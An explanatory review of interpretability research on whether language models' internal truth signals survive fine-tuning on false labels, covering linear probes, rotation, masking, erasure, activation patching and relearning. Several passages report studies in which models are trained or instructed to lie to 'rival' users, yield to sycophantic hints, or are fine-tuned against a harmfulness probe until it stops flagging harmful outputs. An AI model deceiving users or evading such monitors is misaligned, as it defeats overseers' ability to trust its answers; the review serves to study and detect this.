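# Durability of internal truth representations in language models trained on false labels

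## What does it mean to say that false labels hide or erase what a model knows?

Large language models learn a lot about the world from their training text, and some of that knowledge is visible in their activations, the numbers a network computes between receiving a question and giving an answer. Researchers can often use these numbers to tell true statements from false ones, even when the model answers falsely. This information is a truth signal. After the initial training on text, developers train their models further, often on labels (the answers a model learns to reproduce) that contain mistakes. How well the truth signal survives this further training is an open question.

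In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, and twelve facts that it already represented correctly. For each fact, they prepared 120 questions, collected answers that all assumed a false version of the fact, and trained the model on them. One false version was that Remain had won the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union by 52% to 48%. Every resulting model asserted the false version it was trained on when asked new questions on the topic.

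To measure what the model still represented internally, the researchers used a classifier on its activations to score true and false statements about each fact, then subtracted the false score from the true one. The true statement still scored well above the false one for some facts, but the gap was much smaller for others. They also tried training on answers that the model had written while a prompt described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. This pushed most of the twelve differences below zero, meaning the false statement now scored higher. No one could have distinguished the two kinds of model by their answers alone.

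### Activations, probes and the truth direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as

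h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention term adds information from other tokens to produce h′_ℓ, which the MLP term then transforms in place. At the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, a common research model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

A model's activations change with every input, while its weights, the parameters used to compute them, stay fixed once training ends. Fine-tuning resumes training on a smaller dataset. For each example, the procedure compares the model's probabilities with the label and adjusts the weights to make the label more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning sets no target for the activations in the middle layers, so any change to the truth signal there is a side effect. Many experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that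 adds small low-rank weight updates and leaves the original weights unchanged.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) defines it as p(true) = σ(w · h̃), where h̃ is the activation vector minus its average over the training statements, w is a vector with the same number of entries, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w, a direction in activation space, so that statements labelled true score high and statements labelled false score low. Probes are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that a random true item scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the ranking is backwards, which still indicates that the information is present.

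In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) presented the best-known evidence that one such direction can work across many topics. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and recorded the activations at the end of each statement. True and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

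The probes might have picked up only how probable a text is, so Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on likely versus unlikely text with no factual content. These did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. They also tested whether the direction affects the model's output. They took the difference between the average true and average false activation and added it while the 13-billion-parameter model processed false translations. On a scale where 1 means the model labels a falsehood "true" as confidently as it does a real truth, the effect was 0.85. Subtracting the difference while the model processed true translations had an effect of 0.97 toward "false".

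Later work has supported the finding, but in a narrower form. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained that probes fitted only on affirmative statements often fail on statements containing "not" because they blend two directions in the model's activations. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. The other also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statements are negated. The same two directions appeared in Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models.

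Poulis and colleagues then showed that probe performance depends heavily on the layer and the task. Their probes were almost perfect on simple facts about cities, but a probe fitted on counting over two cities dropped to 0.57 when the list grew to five. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes carry over well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but score only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to match a user's stated view. A probe fitted on all these domains together did well on all of them. Current evidence suggests that there are several truth directions, some narrow and some general, meaning that they separate true from false statements across many topics.

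A gap between what a model's activations encode and what it answers can occur without training on false labels. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) measured a 40% difference between the accuracy of probes on LLaMA-7B and the accuracy of the model's answers on a test of common misconceptions. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe identified the correct value in 73.9% of trials where the model had just given the wrong one. A gap found after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the fine-tuning unless someone also measured the gap beforehand.

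### Four possible outcomes

When a model has learned to give its supervisor's wrong answers, one of four things may have happened to its truth signal, and two kinds of probe help to tell which. A frozen probe is fitted before the training under study and left unchanged afterwards. A refit probe is fitted anew on the trained model's activations.

| Outcome | Frozen probe | Refit probe | Editing the signal by hand |
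|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | AUROC stays high | AUROC stays high | Can still shift the answer |
| Rotation | AUROC falls, possibly below 0.5 | AUROC stays high | Works along the new direction |
| Erasure | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5, even with stronger probes | Nothing left to edit |
| Readable but unused | High, or low if the signal also moved | AUROC stays high | Leaves the answer unchanged |

Masking makes the output false but leaves the truth signal in place and readable. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports this pattern after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own sampled answers instead of showing it answers to copy. The models' output had collapsed to a single verdict, yet a frozen probe still separated true from false. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows how masking can work in a very small network. The suppressed feature sat just behind an activation threshold, and restoring one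 number from an earlier checkpoint brought part of it back.

Rotation means that the signal survives but moves to a different direction, so an old probe detects it less well. *Honesty Is a Race* cites work by Nabi (2026) in which training with GRPO rotated a probe's direction, but a refit probe kept its accuracy. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against the average of its group. Barez and colleagues note that a probe fitted at one point in training performs worse when applied at another, so some movement is to be expected in any case.

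A frozen probe can still score well after the truth direction has rotated considerably, so a steady score does not prove that the direction stayed the same. Suppose true and false statements form two round clouds whose centres lie four standard deviations apart. If the line between the centres rotates by an angle θ, the separation along the frozen probe's direction falls to 4 cos θ, and its AUROC is Φ(4 cos θ / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 0.92 at 60 degrees, 0.69 at 80 and 0.5 at 90. Real activations are messier than these round clouds.

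Erasure is the strongest claim, meaning that no probe of reasonable strength can still recover the truth from the activations. It is also the hardest to establish, because it rests on a failure to find something. In one of the small networks in *Hidden not Deleted*, training on other outputs weakened a feature, but stronger probes still found a residue. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) shows the kind of check that a claim of loss needs. After fine-tuning, its readout no longer flagged false facts placed inside a special tag. The model could have started treating them as true, or the representation could have moved to where the readout no longer detected it. Refitting the readout on each trained model still left a difference of at most 0.004 between false and true facts, which counts against simple rotation, at least for that one readout.

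The remaining possibility is that the truth can still be decoded from the model's activations, but no later computation depends on it. Researchers cannot distinguish this from masking with probes alone, so they have to alter the activations and watch the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. The count was easy to decode from certain final-layer activations, but swapping those activations no longer affected the prediction.

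In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions falsely and broke its activations into thousands of small components. About 12% of the components with the most weight in a truth probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 of these shared components flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that mattered only to the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. So part of what this probe picked up contributed to the false answers, but much of the rest had little effect on them.

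Real cases may not fit a single row of the table. A signal can fade in late layers but persist in middle ones, or change direction and weaken at the same time.

### The general direction and the single fact

The word "know" covers both a model's general truth direction and its fact-level knowledge, which is what it stores about one particular fact, such as which city is a country's capital. False labels can damage the two separately. The direction works rather like a gauge, and the stored fact is one of the things it measures.

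In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) changed what models represented as true about a specific topic without breaking the truth probe used to test them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents built around a falsehood, such as that cakes bake at 450°F when the usual figure is 350°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A truth probe fitted on general-knowledge questions in the edited model still classified ordinary statements correctly. On the implanted topic, it mostly scored the falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except where the falsehood was egregious.

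A stricter test in a smaller model looked for any single direction that would classify the implanted falsehoods as false and still classify true statements as true. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn against reading too much into the detections, since such a probe may respond to stylistic traces of the synthetic documents.

The opposite combination also occurs. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, a truth probe became worse at telling those wrong answers from right ones. Yet in multiple-choice questions the models still gave the right answers more probability. The facts were evidently still available to some part of the computation, although the probe had become much worse at detecting them.

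An experiment that measures only one of the two can therefore miss damage to the other. Ten overwritten facts among a thousand test statements would barely lower the AUROC. If the general direction has turned, a frozen probe may make an intact fact look erased.

### Why weak supervision makes this matter

A false label is wrong on the item it labels, whoever produced it. A weak label comes from a supervisor less able than the model being trained, and is right on some items and wrong on others. Weak-to-strong training means training the stronger model on labels or rewards from such a supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people must supervise systems whose work they cannot fully evaluate. In the paper's example, a model writes a million lines of complicated code, and no human reviewer can reliably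 tell whether the code is safe to run.

They hoped that the supervisor would not have to teach the strong model anything new, only draw out what it already represents. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has closed half the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. GPT-4 typically managed roughly that on language tasks with labels from a GPT-2-level model. PGR measures only outputs, so a student with a PGR of 0 might have lost the correct answers, or might still carry them in its activations while reproducing the supervisor's mistakes.

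That second possibility makes probes attractive here, because a probe could read the model's own knowledge without relying on its output when the supervisor cannot check an answer. The differences between the four outcomes matter in practice for the same reason. Under masking, a probe fitted before training would keep working. Under rotation, it would have to be refitted using trustworthy labels, which are scarce when the supervisor cannot check answers. Under erasure, a probe could not recover the knowledge because the model would no longer have it.

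A probe that scores well may still not be tracking truth. Marks and Tegmark could not separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed", and a probe that tracked common belief would fail in the cases where human supervisors are mistaken. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also recounts a dispute over what truth probes measure, since a probe fitted on cases where the model answers truthfully might track either the correct answer or the output the model is about to produce.

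### What counts as prolonged training

"Long" training can mean many steps (single updates of the weights), many passes over the same examples, or a large total change in the weights. A run can easily be long by one of these measures but not by another. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used 1,672 questions at each level of wrongness, while Slocum and colleagues used 80,000 documents in total. With 16 examples per update, one pass takes about 105 steps on the smaller set and 5,000 on the larger. A hundred passes over the smaller set would take more steps than one pass over the larger, but the examples would be far less varied. The total weight change also depends on the learning rate, and LoRA limits the form that change can take.

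The length of training matters because a model's outputs and activations may change at different speeds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied models that had learned an artificial grammar and were then trained on text that lacked some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, while their internal representations remained intact. Slower drift later eroded the representations too. An artificial grammar is very different from facts about the world, but if false labels have the same effect, a researcher who stops training as soon as the answers change would find masking, and one who trains the same model much longer could find erasure.

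## How can hidden, moved and erased knowledge be told apart?

A false answer can result from masking, rotation, erasure or a signal that is readable but unused. Researchers distinguish these cases by running several tests on the same model, starting with its output and ending with a new round of training.

### Five tests and what their results mean

The first thing to check is the model's output. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) compared the probability of each correct answer with the probabilities of seven wrong answers of the same kind. This measure can detect partial knowledge even when a wrong answer is the most probable.

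Researchers next apply the frozen probe and, if its AUROC has fallen, a refit probe. Fitting the second probe requires correct labels, and researchers should test it on statements not used to fit it.

Activation patching replaces activations from one run with activations from another and measures the effect on the output. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) extended it to two models given the same input. To look for hidden knowledge, a researcher can copy an activation from the model trained on false labels into the original model, then run the original's remaining layers. If the output is still correct, the activation probably still carries the fact. Copying an activation from the original model into the trained one tests the trained model's later layers. If the correct answer returns, those layers can still use the information.

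The last test is to train the model on the correct answers again and count the updates it needs. If it recovers an old fact faster than it learns a comparable new one, some trace of the old fact remained in the weights.

| Result after training on false labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers are false, frozen probe's AUROC stays high | Masking, or a signal that the answer no longer depends on; patching or editing has to decide |
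| Frozen probe's accuracy falls, its AUROC does not | All scores have shifted past the old cutoff |
| Frozen probe's AUROC falls, refit probe's stays high | The signal has moved |
| Frozen probe's AUROC falls far below 0.5 | The direction has reversed, or the probe was tracking the model's answer from the start |
| Linear probes stay near 0.5, a stronger probe succeeds | The information survives in a form that linear probes cannot read |
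| All probes stay near 0.5, relearning is fast | The weights keep a trace that the probes do not find |
| All probes stay near 0.5, patching finds nothing, relearning is no faster than for new facts | Erasure |

### A rotation by 60 degrees

Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates. Before training, the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second depends on the topic: 3 for statements about cities and −3 for statements about animals. A probe that classifies a statement as true when its first coordinate is above zero makes no mistakes.

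Training then rotates the whole pattern by 60 degrees, which changes the coordinates (x, y) to (0.5x − 0.87y, 0.87x + 0.5y).

| Statement | Before | After | Frozen probe's score | Refit probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (1, 3) | (−2.1, 2.4) | −2.1 | 1 |
| False, about a city | (−1, 3) | (−3.1, 0.6) | −3.1 | −1 |
| True, about an animal | (1, −3) | (3.1, −0.6) | 3.1 | 1 |
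| False, about an animal | (−1, −3) | (2.1, −2.4) | 2.1 | −1 |

The frozen probe now sorts the statements by topic. It classifies both city statements as false and both animal statements as true, so it gets two of the four wrong. The refit probe adds 0.5 times the first coordinate to 0.87 times the second and classifies all four correctly.

With many topics instead of two, the frozen probe's ranking also breaks down. If topic scores vary with a standard deviation of 3, and truth scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 around 1 and −1, the frozen probe's AUROC after the rotation is

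Φ(2 cos 60° / √(2(0.5² cos² 60° + 3² sin² 60°))) ≈ 0.61

The refit probe's AUROC is still 0.998. For the round clouds in the previous section, a frozen probe's AUROC was 0.92 after the same 60-degree rotation. The drop in a frozen probe's AUROC therefore depends on the angle and on how much unrelated variation the rotation brings into the probe's direction.

Measurements on real models support this. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes on four base models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. He then applied the probes unchanged to models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base models on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, yet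 the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.011. If the activations in each class were spread equally in all directions, rotations of this size would preserve 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes, but the transferred probes kept 88% to 98%. One possible reason is that part of the rotation went into directions that don't affect the probes' scores. These probes detected harmful requests, and the models had not been trained on false labels, so the result shows only that a rotation of this size need not disable a probe.

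*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that frozen probes fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 steps of further training. Dingeto ran the same inputs through the earlier and later versions of each model and fitted an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from one set of activations to the other. This restored the probes in all nine cases without any labels. Rotation accounted for only about half of the drift, and the rest involved stretching and mixing of directions. Such a map could be useful where trustworthy labels are scarce, if someone has kept the original model.

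Dingeto also describes a case where refitting did not help. He trained models to make their activations easier to reconstruct from a text description, and newly fitted probes lost accuracy as well. He concludes that the information was gone, but the probes were linear, so the result only establishes that linearly readable information was lost.

The evidence is often mixed. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning, while a refit probe's fell to 0.792. These drops cannot be divided neatly into knowledge that moved and knowledge that was lost.

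### A moved cutoff

A probe gives each statement a score and classifies it as true if the score is above a cutoff. Suppose true statements score around 2, false ones around −2, and the cutoff is 0. If training lowers every score by 3, true statements score around −1 and false ones around −5. The probe now classifies everything as false, and its accuracy drops to 50%. But true statements still score higher than false ones, so the AUROC has not changed, and moving the cutoff to −3 restores the original accuracy.

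*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this failure in a model fine-tuned against a probe for harmful text. The frozen probe's average scores for harmful and harmless completions both fell, until it no longer flagged any harmful ones. The two classes were still separable, so a new probe could have told them apart. Someone looking only at the share of flagged completions could have concluded that the model no longer represented harmfulness.

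A cutoff can fail on new data even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in his first dataset. On a second dataset, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts because those prompts scored lower. Reports of a probe's accuracy after training on false labels should therefore include its AUROC.

### When truth and the trained answer coincide

A refitted probe can find moved knowledge only if the examples used to fit it distinguish truth from whatever else the probe might pick up. Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* explains precisely how refitting can go wrong.

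He used a game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 on every trial so that no letter always means the same value. The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning with LoRA, while others only received an instruction to deceive rivals.

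In ally trials, the true bit is always the same as the answer the game prescribes. If a researcher fits a truth probe only on these trials, it gets the same activations and labels as a probe for the prescribed answer, so the fitting procedure must return the same probe for both. The fitting data can't show which property that probe reads, however many examples there are. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between the two labels "perfect aliasing".

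In rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Swapping the two classes turns an AUROC of *a* into 1 − *a*. Hence, on rival trials,

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

The truth AUROC and the prescribed-answer AUROC always sum to one, whatever the model represents. A truth AUROC of 0.006 is therefore the same finding as a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.994, and a score far below 0.5 could come from a probe that tracked the prescribed answer all along.

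The remedy is to include rival trials in the fitting data, labelled with the true bit. Jayabahu compared probes fitted with and without rival trials on a Gemma-2-9B model that reinforcement learning had taught to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs, while the probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three. Results were similar for reward-trained Llama and Qwen models that lied to rivals almost every time. The ally-only probe scored 0.056 on Llama and 0.023 on Qwen, and the probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on each.

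The second probe was not just the first with its sign flipped, since their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.59 in four reward-trained models. It also could not have worked by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because no weighted sum of those two recovers the true bit in both roles. However, the second probe was fitted on about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not test the two with equal numbers. The comparison therefore establishes that the bit was still linearly readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

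The algebra allows an ally-fitted probe to succeed. In two reward-trained models that learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-fitted probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The score can also depend on the layer. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe worked well in the earlier layers but fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27.

Weak labels can create the same problem. If a researcher fits a probe only on questions that the weak supervisor labels correctly, the truth and the trained answer agree in every example. The probe may then predict the supervisor's answer on questions that the supervisor gets wrong. To rule this out, the fitting data must include some of those questions with correct labels, and such labels are scarce.

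### When the refit probe is the one that fails

Jayabahu also found a case where the frozen probe was right and the refit probe was badly wrong. He gave an instructed Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, leaving its weights unchanged, and took one wording as the reference. Probes refitted on the ally trials of each of the other wordings had truth AUROCs of between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on the reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across those wordings. For one wording, the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified held-out ally trials perfectly.

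When a probe is refitted after a model has been trained further, both the probe and the model have changed, so a different result could come from either. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, isolated the probe's effect by keeping the activations of sixteen models fixed and changing only the probe's labels. When they labelled statements about made-up entities as true, up to 40% of the probe's truth judgements flipped. They measured the rotation of the probe's direction separately from the shift in its cutoff, which is also good practice when comparing a model before and after training.

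Frozen probes can also mislead. Probes that Jayabahu fitted on both ally and rival trials of the original game fell as low as 0.282 on a version where the model had to work out the bit itself, while refit probes reached 1.000. It is most informative to report both kinds of probe and to fit the refit probe on cases where the truth and the trained answer differ.

The main limit of his results is that the original game stated the true bit in the prompt, so a probe could succeed by finding a retained copy of the input. In the harder version, the model had to infer the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule for turning the comparison into 0 or 1. In Gemma-2-9B, probes could read a stated bit by layer 4, but they stayed at chance on the inferred bit through layer 16 and read it perfectly only in later layers, which counts against simple copying. However, that model was only instructed to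 deceive, not trained to, and it did so on only some trials. Three attempts to use reinforcement learning to teach a model to lie to rivals about an inferred bit all failed. The near-zero and perfect scores in a reliably lying model therefore apply to a fact stated in the prompt, and a fact stored in the weights since pretraining could behave differently.

### Does below-chance accuracy mean erasure?

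*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) interpreted a similar collapse on medical questions as a loss of knowledge. Three models were given multiple-choice exam questions, each followed by a hint that someone with a stated level of training favoured a particular wrong answer. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy on questions the models answered correctly without it fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year student lowered accuracy much less.

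Joswin and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks to read the correct letter from activations on prompts without a hint, then tested them on prompts with one. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, accuracy in the late layers fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Because both kinds of probe failed, they concluded that the hint had erased the correct answer rather than just moved it.

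The low score is weak support for that conclusion. If a hint left only noise, a probe would be right about 25% of the time. An accuracy of 5% means that the probe systematically picks a wrong answer, which the study reports was the hinted letter. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) applies the same kind of frozen probe to models under social pressure. It treats a drop towards 25% as a degraded signal and a drop below 25% as substitution by a wrong answer. Even if a wrong answer replaces the correct one at one place in the network, the correct answer could still survive in another direction.

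Another explanation is that the probe may have learned to read the answer the model was about to give. Without a hint, that was always the correct letter, because this group includes only questions that the model answered correctly without one. Such a probe would score above 90% without the hint and almost never output the correct letter once the hint had changed the model's answer. Fitting a neural network on the same examples does not resolve this ambiguity. A probe fitted on hinted prompts with the correct letters as labels would help, but Joswin and colleagues do not report one.

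Other results in the study suggest that some knowledge survived. The frozen probes could still decode the correct answer from hinted prompts in the layers before the collapse. When asked to reason step by step about a diabetic patient, Gemma derived the same correct laboratory findings with and without the hint, then chose an option that contradicted them. In another example, Qwen changed its medical reasoning, redefining a characteristic odour to fit the physician's answer. The evidence supports the view that a wrong answer becomes dominant in the late layers, but it doesn't establish whether the correct answer could still be decoded there.

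### Probes that detect the fine-tuning itself

The opposite mistake is to assume that a successful probe detects truth when it detects something unrelated. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The "honest" version learned from correct answers and the "dishonest" version from plausible wrong ones. Linear probes were then used to identify which version an activation came from. In four models they reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers, and in the fifth they reached 0.9997.

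A control experiment put this in doubt. Zolfaghari used LoRA to fine-tune two more versions of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes could distinguish these versions almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Each round of LoRA training changes the activations in a distinctive way, so probes should separate two fine-tuned models almost perfectly whatever the models learned.

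The fingerprint's direction overlapped little with the honest–dishonest direction (average cosine similarities were below 0.05), so the fingerprint may not explain the whole result. But when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the honest–dishonest probes' scores dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59. A direction that tracked truth should not depend so heavily on wording. Zolfaghari states that the study does not test whether models track the truth internally. Such a test has to run true and false statements through the same fine-tuned model, so that the fingerprint is present in both classes and cannot separate them.

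### Patching and relearning

Patching avoids some of these difficulties because the original model's later layers interpret the activations, and they can correct for distortions that would make a fixed readout fail. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses patching to score unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge. The study used one model that had learned facts about fictitious authors, a reference model that had never seen those facts, and models trained to forget them.

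For each layer, one test copied the forgetting model's activations into the knowledgeable model and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. Dividing this by the drop from the reference model's activations gives an erasure score from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (knowledge erased). In one example, the drops at layer 11 were 0.088 for the forgetting model's activations and 0.838 for the reference model's, giving a score of 0.105. The score over all relevant layers was 0.209. Reading the same layers through the model's fixed output stage gave 0.801, which would have suggested that most of the fact was erased.

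*TULIP* (2026) objects that when activations are patched into a model that already knows the fact, that model's remaining layers might supply the answer by themselves. Lee and colleagues partly guard against this by using a reference model that lacks the fact. They count only layers where patching in the reference model's activations clearly hurts the answer, and at those layers the receiving model evidently cannot supply the answer alone. For ordinary facts from pretraining, though, there is usually no reference model that has seen everything except the fact. Without one, the method can still rank models by how much they have lost, but researchers cannot tell which score would mean complete erasure. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem because researchers can train a model that never saw them.

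Measured erasure also depends on the form of the question. In a model that Lee and colleagues trained to answer "I don't know", the average erasure score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and other details. Testing with only one kind of question could have suggested substantial loss or almost none, depending on which kind was used.

Relearning tests can detect traces of knowledge in the weights, including traces that never appear in a readable activation. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts under three conditions. The model either learned the correct fact, saw the same names and answer words without the fact, or learned a wrong answer to the same question. It was then trained on about 3,000 other facts, and much of what it had learned faded. The model relearned the correct facts faster than it learned matched facts for which it had seen only the names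 and answer words. Relearning also took about 18% fewer updates than learning entirely new facts. Learning a wrong answer first did not speed up learning the right one, so practice with the question alone does not explain the faster relearning.

However, the model had only partly forgotten the correct answers. When relearning began, it still gave them somewhat more probability if it had once learned them. The relearning advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference. But the result comes from one small model, and an 18% saving is easy to miss without carefully matched controls.

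Relearning tests that train on the answers themselves teach them again. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a version that trains on related paragraphs that omit the answers to the test questions. If accuracy recovers anyway, the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Failure to recover is weaker evidence of removal, because the paragraphs may not have reactivated the fact. Timing also matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, the head start in relearning disappeared for most of the suppressed grammar rules after long enough training.

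### What a probe's success or failure establishes

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model's later layers may not use it. Jayabahu tested this by adding the direction of his perfect truth probe to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. Even when the additions were larger than a typical activation, at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful. In a model only instructed to deceive, the ally-fitted probe identified truth less well than the other probe at the tested layer, but its direction changed the answers more.

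Intervention results can also be ambiguous. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, a very large addition made 57% of answers truthful on rival trials where the bit was 1. But pushing every answer towards "1" would also produce truthful answers on those trials, even if the model made no use of the truth. To be convincing, an intervention has to make answers more truthful for both values of the bit.

A failed probe establishes less, because linear probes can miss information that is present. Suppose two activation coordinates each take the value 0 or 1, and a statement is true exactly when they differ. No straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly, but a small neural network can. Jayabahu's queue task has this structure, because the inferred bit depends on both which queue is longer and which way the rule runs. Both pieces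 of information may therefore already be present in the early layers, even if a linear probe performs at chance there.

Stronger probes can instead overstate what the model knows, because they might work out the answer from information in its activations even when the model itself never does. A useful control is to fit the same probe on a model that never had the knowledge. If the probe succeeds there too, it is probably working out the answer itself. A claim of erasure is persuasive when probes that recovered the truth before training on false labels fail afterwards across several layers and token positions, even when refitted with correct labels and enough examples.

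## Do imperfect labels give a model any reason to keep track of the truth?

Training raises the probability a model assigns to the training labels, whether or not they are correct. Keeping track of the truth helps only if the truth helps predict the labels, which depends on the kind of mistakes they contain.

### Random, inverted and rule-following errors

Suppose half the statements in a training set are true, and a model must predict each one's label, "true" or "false". Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the label in the data. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each label occurs.

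Random errors flip each label with the same probability ε. An ideal model's log-odds for the label "true" are then log((1 − ε)/ε) for a true statement and −log((1 − ε)/ε) for a false one. With 20% flips, these are about 1.39 and −1.39. The noise makes the ideal model less confident, but it still gives the correct label the higher probability for every statement.

A model that ignores the truth can do no better here than guess at random, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. A model that tracks the truth can reach a loss of −ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. This is 0.500 when 20% are flipped, so training has an incentive of 0.193 in loss to favor tracking the truth.

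| Labels flipped | Ideal log-odds for a true statement | Loss saved by tracking the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no upper limit | 0.693 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.193 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −1.39 | 0.193 |
| 100% | no lower limit | 0.693 |

The inverted labels in the bottom row carry as much information about the truth as perfect labels do, because a model can work out the truth and then negate it. Labels contain no information about the truth only when 50% of them are false.

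The saving at 40% is about a tenth of the saving at 20%, so real models may miss it. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports tests of this in which models classified restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative. With 20% of the labels flipped, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-0.5B still reached 92% and 91% accuracy, against 94% for both with clean labels. At 40%, Llama-2 fell to 85% and the much smaller Qwen2 to 58%, although the ideal predictor would have lost no accuracy. One possible reason is that the models memorised individual flipped labels, which the calculation above does not allow for.

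When label errors follow a rule, a model can reach a lower loss by predicting the supervisor's answers than by tracking only the truth. If a supervisor is right on 80% of statements and its mistakes are entirely predictable from the text, a model that tracks only the truth has a loss of at least 0.500, while one that reproduces the supervisor's answers can reach zero. Once a model can predict those answers, also knowing which statements are true does not lower its loss any further.

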